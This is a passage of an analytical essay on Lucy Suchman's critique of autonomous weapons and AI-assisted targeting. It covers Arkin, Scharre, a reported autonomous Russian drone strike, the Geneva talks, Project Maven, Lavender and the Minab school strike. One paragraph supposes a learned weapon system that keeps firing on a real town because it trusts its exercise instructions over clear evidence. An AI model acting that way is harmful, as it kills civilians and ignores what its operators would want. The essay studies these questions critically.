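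Diplomats can't do much with this argument. Humanitarian law deliberately binds both sides equally, whoever started the war, so that even an aggressor's soldiers have reason to spare civilians. A treaty on weapons that also tried to settle which wars are legal would probably never get written, and the invasion of Iraq didn't depend on autonomous weapons. But the chapter points out, as the briefing didn't, that a weapon with perfect discrimination could still be used in an illegal war. Gun's story also suggests a link that Suchman doesn't draw. An invasion needs the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom may refuse or talk to a newspaper, and automation reduces their number.

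### Better than frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the guilt variable, thinks the comparison with people favours machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no fear or anger, and it needn't share people's tendency to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin connects with the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He claims only that robots might break the law less often than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect.

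Suchman's briefing helps Arkin's case more than she may have intended. She writes that distinction is getting harder for human soldiers too, because fighters don't wear uniforms, networks deliver noise along with information, and there is less time to assess either. If people often fail, a machine that failed less would save lives, even without anything she would call judgement. She answers that the burden of proof is on those who promise such machines, and this seems right. Neither she nor Arkin gives error rates for soldiers and machines facing the same targets. Part of Arkin's case also doesn't require autonomy, since the operator of a remote-controlled robot is in no danger from the people on the screen and so can hold fire too.

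Suchman argues that machines cannot apply the laws of war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, worries instead about a machine that applies the law and nothing else. In *Army of None* (2018) he recalls a girl of about five or six who circled his sniper team on an Afghan mountainside with two goats, apparently reporting its position to Taliban fighters. The laws of war set no minimum age for taking part in hostilities, so she may have been a lawful target. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, but a machine that followed the law exactly might have shot her. Scharre doubts that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would hold, and has discussed narrower options such as banning weapons that target people.

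Governments that oppose a ban have relied partly on the prospect of better technology. Suchman quotes the report of the 2015 expert meeting, which records the view that technology "may evolve and meet the requirements", and she remarks that this is not evidence. The United States and Russia have also argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Suchman could agree with that statement, but on her reading existing law already forbids them.

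### Learning without rules

Her premise that designers must specify the conditions for each action fitted the planning programs of the 1980s but was already dated in 2016. Programs learn to recognise dogs from examples that developers have labelled, even though nobody has written a definition of a dog that a computer could execute. The lack of a usable definition of a civilian therefore doesn't prove that a machine can't recognise one.

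In a footnote, Suchman wrote that machine learning doesn't solve the problem because it still relies on "specified data formats rather than open-ended horizons of input". The 2025 version replaced "specified data formats" with "datasets", which is easier to defend but claims less. A typical vision system of 2016 took an image of fixed size and returned one of a fixed set of labels. The general models of 2026 accept photographs, speech and text together and can describe scenes that nobody listed for them. Given a picture of the soldier waving his shirt, such a model could probably report that he seems to be surrendering. The datasets it learned from may limit where it works well, but only testing can show where those limits are.

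Her objection also applies to testing, which requires correct answers. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it, but whether a man standing beside a truck is a civilian may depend on what he did yesterday, and lawyers can disagree even when they know what he did. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance generally treats a civilian who assembles bombs in a workshop as still protected from attack, and several military lawyers have rejected that view. Anyone who builds a test set has to take a side, so a score of 95% would measure agreement with one set of lawyers.

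Suchman pointed out that opponents in combat work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave, so a weapon that identifies targets accurately in tests may not stay accurate in combat. If fighters learn that it spares people carrying shovels, they will carry shovels. The designers may then retrain it to ignore shovels, which would put farmers at risk. Human soldiers face the same tricks, but they don't all share one set of parameters, whereas a trick that fools one copy of a model will usually fool the others.

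Accountability is harder to test. If a model misjudges a surrender, the commander can point out that it passed its tests, and the developer can reply that nobody told them it would be used in that area. States could agree to hold the commander responsible whatever the weapon does, although criminal courts are reluctant to punish people for what they couldn't foresee. Suchman's argument is a good reason to settle who is responsible before deployment, but it doesn't show that a ban is the only way to do so.

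Situational awareness also includes knowing what kind of situation one is in, and training on examples doesn't guarantee that. An army might test a learned system in an exercise, with instructions that describe the people below as actors and the ammunition as blank. If someone then loaded the same system and instructions into an armed drone over a real town, the camera would pick up plenty of evidence that this was not an exercise, such as ambulances and people carrying the wounded. The system would keep firing if it gave its instructions more weight than that evidence.

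That would be Parnas's problem in a system nobody coded by hand. The system could label everything in the picture correctly and still be wrong about whether its instructions applied, and data formats wouldn't explain the failure. A soldier whose officers told him that a village was a firing range full of dummies might shoot too, but one would expect him to stop when he heard someone scream.

### Zaporizhzhia and Geneva

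On 24 August 2026 the New York Times reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by AI had killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and was flying with about five others, none of which transmitted radio signals. According to Meduza, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself picks the final target, such as propane tanks.

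*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Other outlets repeated the report without independently confirming it.

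CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) recounts that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target at a petrol station. If the account is right, the case fits Suchman's argument less neatly than the headlines suggest. A person chose the station, and the software didn't mistake civilians for combatants, because its task was to find tanks of gas. Suchman asked whether engineers could ever encode the distinction between civilians and combatants. The builders of this drone seem not to have needed to encode it, so proof that the problem is unsolvable would probably not have stopped them.

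The day after the Times's report, UN secretary-general António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world would soon cross "a moral red line" if machines began to select people as targets on their own. They called for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle.

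They had put their hopes in a conference of the weapons convention that November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By his account, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention decides by consensus. On the last night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

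On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Any country can still block the resulting text.

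## Her case that accurate strikes do not make targets legitimate

The states in Geneva were arguing about weapons that pick their own targets. The software the United States used against Iran in 2026 proposed targets and left the decision to officers, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied to it. Defenders of such software say it will make strikes more accurate. Suchman thinks calling strikes "accurate" obscures the question of whether their targets are legitimate.

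### What better aim changes

A missile can hit exactly the target an officer chose, even if that target is a wedding. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman distinguishes whether a weapon hits its designated target from whether that target was lawful. She argues that officials present accurate strikes as if accuracy also showed that they had chosen the right targets. In a later essay, she credits the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou with identifying this confusion.

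Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 people it plans to kill, and 200 of them are civilians. If its missiles hit 99% of the people on the list, they kill 792 fighters and 198 civilians. Perfect missiles would kill 800 fighters and 200 civilians. Civilians make up 20% of the listed people killed in both cases, and the perfect missiles kill two more of them.

This calculation leaves out bystanders hit by missiles that miss. If the missiles hit only 80% of the time and each miss killed one bystander, the army would kill 160 civilians from the list and 200 bystanders, 360 in all. At 99% it would kill 198 and 10, or 208. Better aim saves 152 civilians here, a larger benefit than Suchman usually acknowledges. In *AI and National Security*, an interview (Hendrix, 2021), she accepts that drones may kill fewer people than carpet bombing would, but answers that this doesn't excuse strikes that break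 the law. Better aim also saves only people who are not on the list. The 200 civilians on it need somebody to find the mistake, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check.

### The ISIS pickup truck

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to turn drone video into "actionable intelligence" quickly. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, and developers used the images to train programs to find the same kinds of object in new footage. The Pentagon disclosed little about the categories. One reported label was "ISIS pickup truck", and Suchman asks what could make a pickup truck an ISIS truck, since nobody can tell from its shape who is driving it.

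*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in October 2019, on the night American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection was correct, but according to a survivor named Barakat, the vehicle was carrying three labourers home from an olive press. Helicopters killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, and Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

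Where fighters look like everyone else, analysts rely on behaviour. In "pattern of life" analysis, they record how people in an area move and whom they contact, then look for anything unusual or for links to known suspects. Suchman quotes a contractor's slide: "it is by their actions that enemies are visible." She points out that this idea is convenient for the people selling the software, because activity seen from a drone is movement, which a program can measure from one video frame to the next.

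The problem is worse when fighters are rare. In a district of 100,000 people, 100 of them fighters, a program that flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else would flag 90 fighters and 999 other people. About 92% of the people on its list would not be fighters, yet its supplier could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99% of the population correctly.

Suchman's own figures also need careful reading. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The bureau identified 724 of them as children or other civilians and 52 as high-value targets, and classed the remaining 2,565 as "other". In the interview with Hendrix, she said that identified "bad guys" made up around 2% of the dead. That figure covers only high-value targets, and an ordinary fighter would count as "other". The figures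 are damning evidence of how little anyone could establish about the dead, but they don't show that 98% of them were harmless.

Her main case is from Afghanistan, where in February 2010 a drone crew followed a convoy through Uruzgan for hours before American helicopters destroyed it, killing 23 unarmed Afghans. Suchman draws on the geographer Derek Gregory, who argues that the video made its distant viewers feel close to the American troops they wanted to protect, while the Afghans remained strangers. She also quotes the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who doubts that sharper vision helps when viewers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous. The transcript of that night's conversations supports them, since crew members argued with analysts watching the same video who reported a child. But the analysts did see the child, so sharper vision might have helped if the rules had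 made such a report enough to stop the attack.

### Ground truth

Military planners' answer to cases like Uruzgan is to collect more data. Suchman (2023), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, argues that this answer depends on imagining the world as a closed system. The model behind it is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. On her reading, the military treats ambiguity in people's relations on the ground as noise, and expects to extract a clear signal with enough sensors and software. Failures then never count against this expectation, because the military can always attribute them to too little data.

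Better data can't resolve every ambiguity. A farmer may feed the fighters who come to his door because they have guns and he doesn't. More video would show this more clearly but would not establish whose side he is on. Suchman wants situational awareness to include knowing what one doesn't know.

*The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* traces the hope of total visibility to General William Westmoreland, who in 1969 expected an automated battlefield within ten years. The essay's main subject is ground truth, the labels developers use to measure a system's accuracy. If the database lists a house as a militant's because a suspect once made a phone call from it, a program that picks out the same house is counted as accurate, regardless of who lives there.

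Suchman contrasts ground truth with truths on the ground, the lives of the people in the pictures. Her evidence comes from Azmat Khan, a New York Times journalist who analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against ISIS. Khan also investigated on the ground for five years and found death rates far above the official ones. If the military wrongly dismisses a report of dead civilians, the strike stays on record as a success, and a program trained on such records would learn to recommend similar strikes.

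### Racing China

In the 2021 interview, Suchman discussed the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, and the premises she thought it left unexamined in its 750-page final report. Most of its members came from large technology companies, the defence and intelligence agencies, or universities that received Pentagon money. Schmidt called them "a representative team of America". The commission warned that AI would shorten decision times from minutes to seconds, and it recommended more AI so that the United States could keep up. Suchman calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because automation creates the speed.

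She has the same objection to talk of an arms race with China, and adds that once officials describe a race, nobody asks whether the two sides could agree to slow down. The description is self-serving when it comes from people who sell the weapons, but it may still be true. China spends heavily on military AI, and one government can't end a race by refusing to call it one. Suchman's stronger argument is that rivalry doesn't show that a particular purchase is useful. Even if China is ahead, someone still has to explain why a list of buildings in another country must be ready in minutes.

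### Habsora

In November 2023 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which generates targets in Gaza from surveillance data. His Israeli intelligence sources said the army had allowed more bombing of non-military targets and loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths. It was bombing high-rise residential and public buildings, known as "power targets", partly to shock the population. Such a campaign needs a steady supply of targets, and a former intelligence officer described the result as a "mass assassination factory".

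Suchman responded in January 2024 with an essay for the AI Now Institute. She concluded that the case for AI targeting had moved from precision to the rate of destruction, and that precision had been a pretext for criminal killing. She relied on a remark by the Israeli military spokesman Daniel Hagari that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". But Hagari was talking about the bombing as a whole, and his remark doesn't establish how reliable Habsora's lists were. She also put civilian casualties above 25,000, but that was roughly the number of deaths Gaza's health ministry was then reporting, and the ministry's count did not separate civilians from fighters.

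Abraham's second report, in April 2024, gives her a better example. It described Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to known militants and marked some 37,000 as probable militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that it belonged to a man. At that rate a single officer could review all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days, but this check falls far short of meaningful human control because it would catch only the women marked by mistake.

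The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian that month, denying that it used an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the statement describes the rules and Abraham's sources described what they did.

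Much of what Abraham reported doesn't depend on software. If commanders raise the number of civilian deaths they will accept, more civilians will die even when every entry on the target list is correct. Faster software lets commanders carry out such strikes more often.

### Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, beginning a campaign that reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. They say the pace was more than double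 that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and worry that officers will defer to a model that writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates.

On the first day two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

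Most of what is known about AI's part comes from people involved in that inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and a wall between the school and the compound. Some analysts had noticed this, but their information never reached the database. Maven then included the site among its recommended targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the team of civilian-harm specialists, weakened by staff cuts, did not assess the site.

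The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Bloomberg's sources blamed Maven, which combines many programs, but nothing EconoTimes relays from them links Claude to the school. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment. It is also unclear whether Maven did anything worse than pass on a bad entry.

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An officer who doubted the target telephoned colleagues before the raid, but it went ahead. A slower process at Minab might also have failed, but the school was a fixed building that had been visible for years, and nothing about it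 required a decision in minutes.

The Minab strike fits Suchman's distinction almost exactly, since the missiles hit the site on the list, but it fits her wider argument less well. She holds that categories such as "combatant" are too unstable to automate, but nobody disputes that a primary school full of children is civilian. In 2020 she wrote of misidentified targets that "there is no technological solution to this problem." There may have been a partial solution for this target, because a program comparing old entries with recent images could have flagged the playground. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

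### A bad list or a permissive policy

In 2021 Robert Work, then vice-chair of Schmidt's commission, defended AI targeting by arguing that misidentified targets are the biggest cause of unintended attacks. If AI identifies targets better than people do, he said, fewer civilians will die, so there is a "moral imperative" to find out whether it does. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* Suchman calls this magical thinking, because an automated system is limited by the knowledge that goes into it. Such a system can, however, combine what different people know, and at Minab that could have been enough to identify the target correctly.

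Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can make that kind of error happen faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

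Work called his idea a hypothesis, and testing it requires looking at the number of civilians targeted as well as their share of the list. Suppose software halves the share of civilians on the list of 1,000, from 20% to 10%, but makes the list five times as long. The number of civilians on it would rise from 200 to 500. Identification would be more accurate, as Work proposed, but more civilians would die, as Suchman feared.

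Somalia is the closest thing to a test so far. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports figures from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm and worked with Shabibi. In the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

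Neither part can be clearly attributed to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Looser rules could produce more strikes, and deadlier ones, without any software. The figures don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians, but they can't show that it killed them either.

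To tell a bad list from a permissive policy, investigators would need records made before each strike of what officers believed the target was, how many civilians they expected to kill and how many they were allowed to kill. Investigators could then compare those records with what they found on the ground. If the list was bad, the building would turn out to be something else, and people would have died where officers expected no civilians. If the policy was to blame, the target would match the list and the deaths would be close to the number the commander had accepted. Insiders' accounts suggest that the problem was a bad list in Minab and policy in the case of Gaza's power targets. Lavender is harder to classify because somebody had to choose the score at which a person became a target. Setting that threshold is a policy decision, but a lower threshold also makes the list longer and probably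 worse.

Measuring what the software contributes would take a further comparison of strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Alternatively, the Pentagon could run Maven on old target lists with known mistakes and count how many it catches and how many new ones it adds. Outsiders can't do either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In October, Congressman Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date for the Minab findings by the 26th. The findings were still unpublished a month after that deadline.
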